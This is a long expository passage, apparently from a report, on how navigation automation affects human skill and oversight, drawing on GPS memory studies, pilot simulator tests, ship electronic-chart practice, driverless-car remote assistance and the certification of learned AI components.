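Dahmani and Bohbot invited all their drivers back about three years later, and 13 came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some of the tests. The correlation was −0.52 for map drawing and −0.68 for the second trial with regrouped paths, after allowing for earlier scores and earlier GPS use. The first trial with regrouped paths showed almost no correlation (0.05).

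These correlations are large, but the group is so small that two or three unusual drivers could change the result. By the usual two-sided test, a correlation among 13 people has to reach about 0.55 to be significant. Dahmani and Bohbot used a more lenient method that treated −0.32 as significant. They warn against strong conclusions in their discussion, but state in their abstract that GPS use led to the decline.

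An alternative explanation is that poor navigators use guidance more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because heavy users did not rate their sense of direction any lower. Their argument depends on the ratings reflecting ability, and in this group they didn't. Drivers who rated themselves highly did worse after the paths were regrouped, and the ratings had no significant relation to performance in the other maze. In the follow-up, the interval for the link between GPS use and change in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which excludes almost no possible values.

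Morrissey's study of older drivers gives some support to the reverse explanation, that people who are unsure of their way use GPS for reassurance. Frequent users had less confidence in their orientation but did no worse on the tests. Topete and colleagues point out that the two explanations could both be true, with unsure people using GPS more and then losing practice.

Researchers can separate the two only by deciding who uses the device. *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018) came closest to doing this. Over three months, 17 people spent an average of 33 hours using glasses that displayed GPS directions, while 16 others found their way on foot without GPS. The glasses had no significant effect on how well people later found their way through a virtual city without a map.

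Resting brain scans showed slightly weaker links between the hippocampus and some other regions among the users, and slightly stronger ones among the others. But only 6 of 63 links with the right hippocampus changed, and chance alone would produce about three. The researchers also put people who wore spectacles in the group without the device, so assignment was not random. A trial this short and small could easily miss a slow decline. Topete and colleagues calculated that they needed 191 people for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and a trial of lasting decline would probably need to follow at least that many for several years. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim that GPS damages drivers' spatial memory is plausible but unproved.

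### Pilots and ships' officers

The evidence of lost skill is stronger for pilots. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, removing automation in stages. The pilots still flew reasonably well without the autopilot and the display that shows which control inputs to make. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 with the autopilot on. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test of 16 pilots could miss a moderate effect.

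The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons and charts, without the flight management computer. Seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, most of them by miles. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

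The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong when the altimeter lagged, but five did not check another altimeter, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. To serve as a backup, a pilot has to notice a fault and also work out which instrument to believe.

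Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that following the computer's work closely may preserve navigation skill. Another possible explanation is that less conscientious pilots both daydream more and navigate worse.

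The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it cannot measure how much skill they had lost. All of them had trained thoroughly in beacon navigation, and none still practised it. The simulator task was also harder than a real flight in one respect, because the second pilot had orders not to point out mistakes. Some evidence of loss over time comes from an older experiment, which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported in 1971. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills held up well, but memory for procedures and awareness of position had deteriorated significantly.

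There seems to be no comparable measurement of how well ships' officers fix their position by radar, compass bearings or the stars. Taking a fix by hand involves choosing landmarks, plotting lines and judging whether the result makes sense, which resembles the mental work that gave the pilots trouble. Officers probably lose that skill without practice, but this is an inference from another profession. The British coastguard agency's 2026 advice to practise the old methods shows that regulators are worried, but not how far the skill has declined. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by covering the satellite display on a simulated bridge, asking officers to fix the ship's position every quarter of an hour, and comparing their accuracy with how recently they had last done it by hand.

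### Guidance designed to preserve learning

If guidance reduces learning because people stop noticing their surroundings, an app could draw their attention back. The usual proposal is to say "turn left at the church" instead of "turn left in 200 metres". *LandmarkLens* (2026) cites research in real environments reporting that such instructions help people learn more about their surroundings without trying.

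A newer test, *Navig-AI-tion* (2026), was less encouraging. An AI model wrote walking directions that mentioned landmarks. Users preferred these to Google Maps directions but were no more accurate when asked to point towards places. At one dead end, the AI's directions led to eight wrong turns, compared with three for Google Maps. Adding a sound that seemed to come from the correct direction cut the number to zero. The sound helps people reach their destination, but it also leaves them with one less decision to make.

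Taking instructions away does not reliably help people learn a route. Savino, de Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility*, tested 195 people walking with either turn-by-turn directions or just a map with the route drawn on it. The groups did not differ significantly in navigation errors, glances at the phone or how well they could draw the route afterwards. Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg (2025), in *This is not the way*, found that constant cues to overall direction did not improve learning in virtual reality.

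Even so, people can remember a good deal from a guided walk. *Lost or lasting?* tested people two years after a single walk with a mobile map that highlighted landmarks, and several kinds of spatial memory were still better than chance. It made no difference whether the landmarks were abstract or realistic. People who relied more on GPS remembered distances less well, but there was no such link for the other measures. None of these designs has yet been shown to preserve a user's ability to navigate without help over several years, which a backup would need.

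### When a lost skill matters

People often reply that a lost skill matters only if someone will need it. This is persuasive for most city drivers. A driver who saves three minutes on each of 200 trips a year through guidance saves ten hours, and loses only one if a dead phone leaves them lost for an hour once a year. A lost driver can also stop, read the signs or ask someone. The argument is stronger for passengers in driverless taxis, because they don't navigate at all.

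Among the older drivers in Morrissey's study who were poorer wayfinders, those who used GPS drove more than those who did not. GPS may not be the cause, since people who travel further have more reason to use it. Still, telling an anxious 75-year-old to practise without GPS could lead to fewer trips, and nobody has demonstrated the decline that the practice is meant to prevent.

People who cannot stop and ask for directions need navigation skills of their own in case a device fails. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of Inuit travellers, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and the stars. The direct route on a GPS screen may cross unsafe ground, and a traveller who depends on the device may die if it breaks down. Pilots and ships' officers are in a similar position, and they lose GPS often enough to need a backup.

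People also need the skill while a device is still working, because someone with a rough idea of where they should be can notice that it is wrong, as the Royal Majesty's officers failed to do. An ordinary driver can usually check the device well enough by looking at the road, since recognizing the danger of a flooded lane or a missing bridge doesn't require remembering the area. A pilot in cloud has no such view and has to compare the display with a mental picture of the route.

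Casner and colleagues therefore recommend that pilots practise navigation and fault diagnosis more often, in flight or on computer-based simulators. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, which would cost less, but they doubt how well people can concentrate on a system that seldom fails. The practice also has to be varied. Pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulator than those who didn't, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

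## Human oversight as observed on ships, in vehicles and in remote centres

The international training convention for seafarers requires officers who navigate by electronic chart to check the ship's position by independent means at appropriate intervals. This check depends on officers who distrust the screen a little, know another way to fix the position and have time to use it. British and Danish accident investigators repeatedly found groundings in which nobody on the bridge met all three conditions. In 2018 they went to sea to find out whether those ships were unusual.

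### What investigators saw on 31 ships

*Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), by the British and Danish marine accident investigation bodies (MAIB and DMAIB), draws on interviews with 155 users of electronic charts (ECDIS). The investigators also watched officers at work aboard 31 ships of various types on voyages in European waters between February and July 2018.

ECDIS users agreed that seeing the ship's position in real time made navigation safer, but they thought much less of the alarms. *Application and usability of ECDIS* (Hilduberg and Moll, 2021), a joint statement by the heads of the two boards, reports that most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts. The full study, DMAIB's *ECDIS Application and Usability*, reports that some left the warning distances unset, some muted the sound, and some physically disabled the sounder where the system did not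 allow muting.

An electronic chart system (ECDIS) separates safe from unsafe water along a depth line called the safety contour, and sounds an alarm when the ship is about to cross it. The system can use only the depth lines in the chart. If a ship needs 12 metres of water and the chart has lines at 10 and 20 metres, the system has to use the 20-metre line, so it treats a safe channel 15 metres deep as dangerous. An officer who hears that alarm all the way into port learns to ignore it. Some of the officers who planned voyages also confused the safety contour with the safety depth, a separate setting that only changes how individual soundings look on the screen.

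Silencing alarms does little harm in a buoyed channel in daylight, with a pilot aboard and several people watching the water. The investigators found the practice harder to understand on coastal passages, where alarms are rarer and a lone officer may not be looking at the screen. In August 2011, the officer on watch on the CSL Thames turned towards shallow water to avoid another vessel and ran the ship aground in the Sound of Mull, Scotland. The officer was not monitoring the ECDIS, its audible alarm was off, and the safety contour did not suit the ship's draught. Alarms probably stay off partly because many officers in the study were reluctant to change settings, in case they could not get the old ones back.

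Masters and pilots complained that young officers stare at the screen instead of looking out of the window, but the observers saw officers become absorbed in it only in busy water, when they most needed to look outside. Crossing the Bay of Biscay, officers sat beside the electronic chart display (ECDIS) for hours and seldom looked at it, because almost nothing on it moved.

The independent position check rarely revealed a discrepancy, so some officers thought it a waste of effort, especially when they had to draw bearing lines with a trackball. Many preferred to overlay the radar picture on the chart, where they could quickly spot a false position because the coastlines would not match. Some port inspectors would not accept this as a check, so they were in effect asking for the slower method, which officers have more reason to skip.

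Few officers had trained for a system failure. Some ships held drills, but these were mostly discussions around a table because masters did not like to disconnect the GPS. DMAIB concludes that the paper-chart skills officers would need to take over are eroding, although its investigators did not test anyone's skills.

The study gives no rates, and its fieldwork is now eight years old. But officers are probably more careful with an accident investigator on the bridge, so ordinary practice may have been worse than what the observers saw. In a 2019 insurer's survey that DMAIB quotes, 45 percent of respondents, and 60 percent of the third officers among them, agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them.

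### What remote staff do for driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi has nobody on watch. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do instead. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only offer information or advice, which the truck follows only if it finds a safe way to do so. Most of the others described a similar arrangement. Tesla, the exception, said its staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, taking over at no more than 2 mph and going no faster than 10 mph.

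When a Waymo car's software is uncertain, the car sends a request to the next free agent with the right certificate, who reviews it, answers and returns to the pool. Some requests are about whether the cabin is clean, and others about how to get round an obstacle. Waymo also says in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before anyone replies.

Unlike a ship's watch, Waymo's agents do not monitor the cars, so they cannot notice a mistake that a car's software has not detected. For example, a car that mistakes a row of cones for an open lane would not send them a request for help.

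Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty at any time at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000. That is one agent to 43 vehicles, but the ratio means little when agents share a pool and some of the cars are parked. The company treats its actual operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential. Its published figures allow a rough estimate of the workload. Seventy agents around the clock make 11,760 agent-hours a week, in which the fleet drives about 4 million miles:

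$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{70 \times 168} \approx 340 \text{ miles per agent-hour}$$

If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could each give 120 an hour, which together would be one every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate could be a hundredth of that. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests is not informative because most never get a human answer, but that is a fair reason to publish the number that do.

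Working hours and breaks also vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work under seven hours and rest for ten minutes in every 75. Answering occasional questions dulls attention less than watching a static screen, so the laboratory findings on vigilance may not apply. However, no company gave evidence that its shifts are short enough to keep staff alert.

The senator's office is very concerned about transmission delays. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where half of its agents work. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

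When the agent is giving advice, the time the agent takes to respond matters far more. Waymo says the whole exchange takes seconds. At 35 mph, an approaching car covers about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds and 78 metres in five seconds. The street may therefore have changed by the time the agent answers, so the car has to check again before it moves. The agent also sees the street through the car's cameras and sensors. If a parked lorry blocks the car's view of a child, it blocks the agent's view too, so the agent is a much weaker cross-check than a person standing on the pavement.

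### A wrong answer at a school bus

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

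A Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

The Waymo had responded correctly to the bus before the remote agent's answer led it to pass illegally, as five other vehicles did that morning. The senator's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, so the licence is an unlikely explanation, and the NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered as they did.

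The companies say that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. This protection works when the car can detect the danger itself, such as a cyclist in the suggested path, but it works badly when the advice is about something the car could not determine with confidence. The question also combined two questions, so a "No" could mean either that this was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

A car could still treat the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the signals are active, and agents get such questions right 98 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

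$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.02}{0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.98} \approx 4.5 \text{ percent}$$

If wrongly passing a school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the chance that passing is wrong is below about 1 percent. One agent's "No" does not bring the chance that low. A second agent who independently reached the same answer would lower it to about 0.1 percent, but this would take a few more seconds.

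The NTSB is still investigating. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency has added a case from 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced planned legislation on where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is permitted and what companies must report.

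### One operator and several ships

Shipping companies want onshore centres where one person supervises several ships. Almost all the evidence on whether people can do this comes from simulators.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people, including navigators and video gamers. Each participant first took over when the automation detected a critical event and alerted them, then had to spot a second event unaided. Participants did worse when they supervised three vessels rather than one, had 20 seconds to respond rather than 60, or lacked decision-support software. Half an hour of passive watching affected boredom but made only a small difference to performance. This is mildly reassuring, although a real watch lasts for hours. The navigators did no better than the gamers, which may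 mean that gaming skills transfer well or that the scenarios demanded little seamanship.

*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) also found a higher workload with three ships than with one. In a related experiment, reported in *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023), eight experienced navigators and traffic controllers supervised three ships crossing the Oslo fjord. The eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for six of them. Five of those six spent 60 to 90 percent of the time looking at the map, averaging over two-thirds.

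When a small boat came onto a collision course with one of the ships, the participants turned to the video from the ship's bridge, although the researchers had designed the event so that the boat appeared on the map but not in the camera view. Høstmark and colleagues suspect a kind of tunnel vision, in which an operator under stress fixates on one source of information. Only four people's data covered this event, and the scenario was a recording, so nobody could intervene.

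Other studies are just as small. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* put six people in charge of simulated cargo ships and concluded that human problems can remain even when engineers assume every component is reliable. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a rare trial on the water, in which five people overrode a research vessel. It also asked experts to imagine being the captain of ten ferries, but did not observe anyone supervising that many.

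Increasing the number of supervised ships from three to ten makes it about twelve times as likely that two or more will need attention at once, if each ship needs attention 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability rises from 0.7 percent to 8.6 percent. Fog or GPS jamming would raise it further, since every ship in the area might request help at the same time, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

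### Four conditions for effective oversight

To prevent harm from a fault, a supervisor must notice it, understand it, have the authority to act, and act in time. The table applies these conditions to a driver following a phone app, an officer alone on watch, and a remote agent for a driverless taxi.

| | App user | Ship's officer | Remote agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the fault | If it shows through the windscreen | If an alarm is on, or the officer checks another source | If the car asks |
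| Understands it | Usually, since the road is in view | Often not, for lack of training in diagnosing faults | From one question and the car's own sensors |
| Acts in time | Usually, by braking | Usually in open water, perhaps not near a reef | If the car has stopped to wait |
| Has authority | Yes | Yes, and can call the master | Only to advise, and the car may refuse |

A supervisor must meet all four conditions, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. The officers of the Royal Majesty had full authority and more than a day to act, but did not notice that the position was wrong. The crew of the Manawanui noticed at once that the ship was not turning, but misunderstood why and ran out of time. A supervisor who meets each condition nine times in ten when the earlier ones are met will meet all four only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

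Drivers using navigation apps are in the best position to oversee the guidance, although many have driven into rivers. A driver who is told to make a U-turn at the mouth of a tunnel can see the danger, understand it and drive on. The driver at the collapsed bridge in Hickory was equally free to ignore the guidance, but in the dark and rain he probably saw no sign of danger until it was too late.

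An employer can easily grant the authority to intervene, but in practice that authority also depends on what happens to people who use it. Ocean Autonomy's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* raises the possibility that penalties for taking control could affect critical decisions. A captain who has to justify every takeover, including those that turn out to be unnecessary, has a reason to wait longer. Waiting uses up the time that the third condition requires, and the takeover experiments showed that people already need some of that time just to respond.

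### Who is legally in charge

A driver who follows an app's directions is still legally responsible for how they drive. An app's maker may also face a civil claim, as Google does over the bridge at Hickory, but that does not excuse a driver who turns into oncoming traffic.

The same is broadly true when the machine steers and a person supervises. A person whose car keeps its own lane and speed is still the driver. The pilot in command has final authority over an aircraft, and a ship's officer on watch acts for the master, who keeps overall responsibility. The law in effect assumes that all four conditions hold, but the study of electronic charts shows that this can be far from true.

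When a vehicle drives itself, legislators have to decide who is legally responsible for it. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not anyone is aboard. The company, rather than the agent in Michigan, is therefore answerable for passing the bus in Austin.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more finely. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take the controls. While the system is driving, that person is generally immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives, such as running a red light, but remains responsible for matters like insurance. If the car signals the person to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed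 for the handover runs out.

A licensed operator must oversee the vehicle on journeys with no user-in-charge. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet ruled on how much time a fair handover needs.

Regulators are keeping a person in the role of ship's master. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* explains that even a fully autonomous ship will have a human master who is ultimately responsible for it and may be overseeing other ships at the same time.

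### Responsibility and blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that such arrangements can turn a person into a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a supervisor with little real control absorbs the blame and protects the company that designed the system.

The best-known example is from March 2018, when a test car running Uber's own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little about drivers' complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.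 Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Those who want a named supervisor can cite the same case, since a driver who watched the road might have saved a life. They can also argue that people don't check when everyone shares the responsibility. The officers of the Royal Majesty are good evidence for this, since each assumed that the others were using a different source. But the threat of blame does not reliably make people notice more, and it made no significant difference to the pilots whom Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested.

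Holding people responsible probably does more good at an earlier stage, when someone decides how many vehicles an agent handles, which alarms sound, or whether to send the fleet out in a storm. A ship's master, for example, can post a second lookout or delay sailing. Whoever makes these decisions can create the four conditions, so it is reasonable to hold them to account when the conditions are missing. In Britain, the licensed operator could fill this role for driverless cars, provided that regulators examine staffing and training as well as the actions of the last person to use the controls.

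Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This protects the next car that requests help, and agents can't easily hide errors to escape the penalty because the company logs every exchange. But the agent in Novi controlled only the answer, while other people at Waymo decided how to word the question and whether one reply was enough to send the car past the bus.

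## Tests, certification and safety cases before use

Long before a Waymo in Austin sent a query about a school bus to Michigan, engineers had decided how much the reply would influence the car. Certification lets people outside the company examine such decisions before anyone's safety depends on them. The evidence they can demand ranges from thousands of pages for an airliner's flight computer to none for a phone's navigation app.

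### Aircraft software and the severity of failure

An aircraft maker starts by working out the worst thing that could happen if each function failed. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be and the more checking the software needs. The usual software standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011, and both the FAA and EASA accept it.

| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate on an airliner, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
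|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (loss of the aircraft) | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| Hazardous (serious injuries or a few deaths) | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every branch |
| Major (much more work for the crew) | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | No fixed figure | D | 26 | No set coverage of the code |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | Nothing |

A terrain alarm might be designed to sound when the aircraft is low, closing on high ground and not set up for landing. Level B requires tests of both branches, so two tests are enough, one with the alarm and one without. Level A requires at least four, because testers must show that changing each condition alone can switch the alarm on or off. The four tests would catch a programmer's error of typing "or" instead of "and", which the two could easily miss.

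The permitted failure rates apply to aircraft systems, and nobody can calculate a failure rate for a program. Software doesn't wear out. It gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same inputs, and no formula gives the chance that programmers left such an error in. Level A therefore describes how carefully the developers worked rather than how often the program fails. Airliners' good safety record suggests that this care is effective, though it can't show which of the 71 objectives contribute to it.

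Testing against requirements also won't reveal a bad requirement. The Royal Majesty's autopilot ignored the "invalid" mark on its position data because its designers had not expected a GPS receiver to send dead-reckoned positions. A program that correctly implemented their specification would have passed a test against it.

### Checks on navigation data

A companion standard, DO-200B, covers the companies that turn official aeronautical information into databases. Governments publish most changes on fixed dates 28 days apart, so that charts and aircraft databases can change together. The supplier must record where each item came from and show that it is accurate and complete enough for its use. Regulators approve the supplier's process instead of inspecting every waypoint. Each file carries a check number calculated from its contents. With a 32-bit number, about one in four billion random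 corruptions would go undetected.

These controls are very good at detecting accidental changes to the data but less good at catching misunderstandings. In the Cali database, R led to the Romeo beacon with the right coordinates, so the file could have passed every check for corruption. The problem was that the database didn't match the printed chart. The FAA panel that left database mistakes out of its integrity calculation was relying on this whole chain, including the pilots' own checks.

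### Why learned components fit badly

The aviation software standard DO-178C requires engineers to trace each part of the code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. This doesn't work for a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image, because its behavior depends on millions of numbers produced by training, and no engineer can say which requirement any one of them serves. The code mostly multiplies and adds, so a single photograph can exercise nearly every line. Tests may run 100 percent of the code before anyone knows whether the network can find a runway in fog.

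More testing alone doesn't make the method adequate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the network misses fewer than one runway in ten million, testers would need about 30 million images without a miss. The images would also have to be independent, but successive frames from one landing approach are nearly identical.

Proof can work on a small scale. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved safety properties of neural networks built for a drone collision-avoidance system. Each network took only five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could define exactly what "close and approaching from the left" meant, but nobody can define that precisely which camera images contain a runway. A more practical approach is to put a conventional program around the network, for example to reject any suggested path too far from the radio landing beam.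 Most of the safety then depends on software that engineers know how to certify, but this works only where a simple independent check exists.

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works jointly with one, and level 3 acts largely by itself. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering levels 1 and 2. Its approach shifts much of the assurance work from code to data. Developers have to define the conditions in which the learned part will work, show that the training and test data represent them, and find out how it behaves at the limits of those conditions.

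The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates learned AI, which engineers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A frozen network does not change after testing, so its test results still describe it a year later. The roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses, but it sets out principles rather than certification criteria. American and European engineers have been drafting a shared process standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, to supply the detail. Neither the roadmap nor the draft standard gives manufacturers a way to certify a learned system that navigates an airliner unsupervised.

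### Cars that fail with nothing broken

Car engineers use separate standards for broken parts and inadequate designs. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a snapped sensor cable or a crashed program. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers a system that works as its engineers intended but is still inadequate for the situation. A second camera protects against a broken one, but low sun will blind two identical cameras at once. Waymo mentions no broken part in its filing on the San Antonio flood, where the car detected the water and drove on.

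Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, meaning circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as standing water that reflects the sky. They then improve the design, restrict where the car may operate, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Dangerous situations that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Testing can reveal some of them, but it can't show that none are left.

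There is a way to estimate how many surprises remain, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised while breaking codes. Suppose a million miles of testing have turned up 200 kinds of surprising situation, 40 of which occurred only once. The estimated rate of new kinds is the number seen once, divided by the distance:

$$\frac{40}{1{,}000{,}000} = \text{one new kind every 25,000 miles}$$

A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would at first meet more than 20 new kinds of situation a day. Most would be harmless, and the rate would fall as the fleet drove more. But a company with these results would have little reason to say it had seen nearly everything.

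### A safety case for flooded roads

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Philip Koopman as its principal author, describes what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should contain. It gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. An independent assessor reviews the safety case. The developer must also choose measurements that would show if part of the argument stops being true once the cars are in service.

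For example, suppose a company wants to claim that its driverless car will not enter a flooded road. Nobody could prove this, because the claim allows no exceptions and would cover even a puddle. Evidence could support the narrower claim that, when water too deep to cross lies on the car's normal route, the car drives into it at most once in 10,000 times.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
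|---|---|---|
| Weather controls keep cars away from 95 percent of such floods | Two years of forecasts compared with road closures | A burst water main floods a street on a dry day |
| The car detects deep water in time to stop | 3,000 encounters, recorded or staged, with no misses | At night, still water looks like wet tarmac |
| Having detected it, the car stops | Braking tests in rain from 40 mph | The software gives more weight to not blocking traffic |
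| Having stopped, the car stays out | Drills in which remote staff refuse to send it on | Staff can't judge the depth from the car's cameras |
| The company learns of any failure | Logs of every flood that a car detects | A car that missed the water logs nothing |

Waymo's interim remedy for the San Antonio flood was of the kind in the first row, while the failure itself belonged in the third.

The braking row rests on an unstated assumption that the detector recognises deep water from far enough away for the car to stop. A car at 40 mph covers about 9 metres during half a second of processing, then needs another 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road, so the detector has to recognise the water from about 49 metres away. No number of encounters staged at 20 metres would support the claim.

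The evidence seems strong enough if the last steps always work. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below one in 1,000. Only 5 percent of floods get past the weather controls, so the car would enter at most:

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

That comfortably meets the target, but the multiplication is valid only if the detector does as well on the floods the controls miss as on the rest. It may do much worse, because these are likely to be sudden floods, in heavy rain and often in the dark. If it misses one in 20 of them, the car enters one flood in 400, 25 times the permitted rate. The company would have to test the detector on sudden night floods, since another 3,000 daytime encounters would hardly help.

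Then the company updates the detector to keep its cars from braking for harmless wet patches. The planner stops the car when the detector puts the chance of deep water above 30 percent. For a certain flooded underpass at night, the old detector gave 45 percent and the new one gives 25 percent, so the car now drives in, although the planner and brakes have not changed.

The update does not affect the weather evidence, but it removes most of the support for the detection claim, because all 3,000 encounters tested the old detector. Engineers can replay recordings through the new version overnight, but they have to stage the other encounters again. If only 300 exist as recordings, a replay with no misses supports a miss rate of one in 100. Even on the original assumption, the car might then enter one flood in 2,000, and the claim fails until the company has repeated the tests. The staff drills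 may also be out of date, since the cars will send fewer and probably harder questions. Waymo's school-bus release had a similar indirect effect.

### Whether safety cases hide doubts or expose them

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at MIT, has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. If a company asks engineers to show that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and stop once they have found plenty. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe.

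The loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, supports her view. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the fleet over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. They had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. The manufacturer had left more than 40 percent of the hazards unresolved. An independent adviser was also involved, which shows that including an outsider does not by itself make a safety case sound.

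Defenders reply that engineers make assumptions whatever method they use, and that a safety case at least makes them write the assumptions down. An outsider reading the flood example can question the step that multiplies 5 percent by one in 1,000. A report that the car had passed 3,000 tests would give that reader much less to question. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and call them "risk cases", to turn attention to what could go wrong.

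The defence is convincing when a safety case includes a serious attempt to defeat each claim, but weak when a company writes the case after fixing the launch date. Much depends on the assessor, who has a reason to look for the underpass at night if they can delay the launch and don't rely on the company for their next contract. Publishing the case would also help, because a rival or a flood engineer may have a doubt that never occurred to the developer.

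### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for self-driving cars, which are built around this method. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and show that its tests and simulations are credible and that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It must also monitor the vehicles in service, report on their performance and fit a recorder for safety data. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

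The same rules exist in two legal forms. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 binds countries such as Japan, South Korea and the EU's members, where a regulator must approve a vehicle before sale. One country's approval is valid in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, each of which decides whether to adopt it into national law. Both forms also cover cars that need a person ready to take over on request, and prohibit AI that modifies itself. That ban resembles the FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI.

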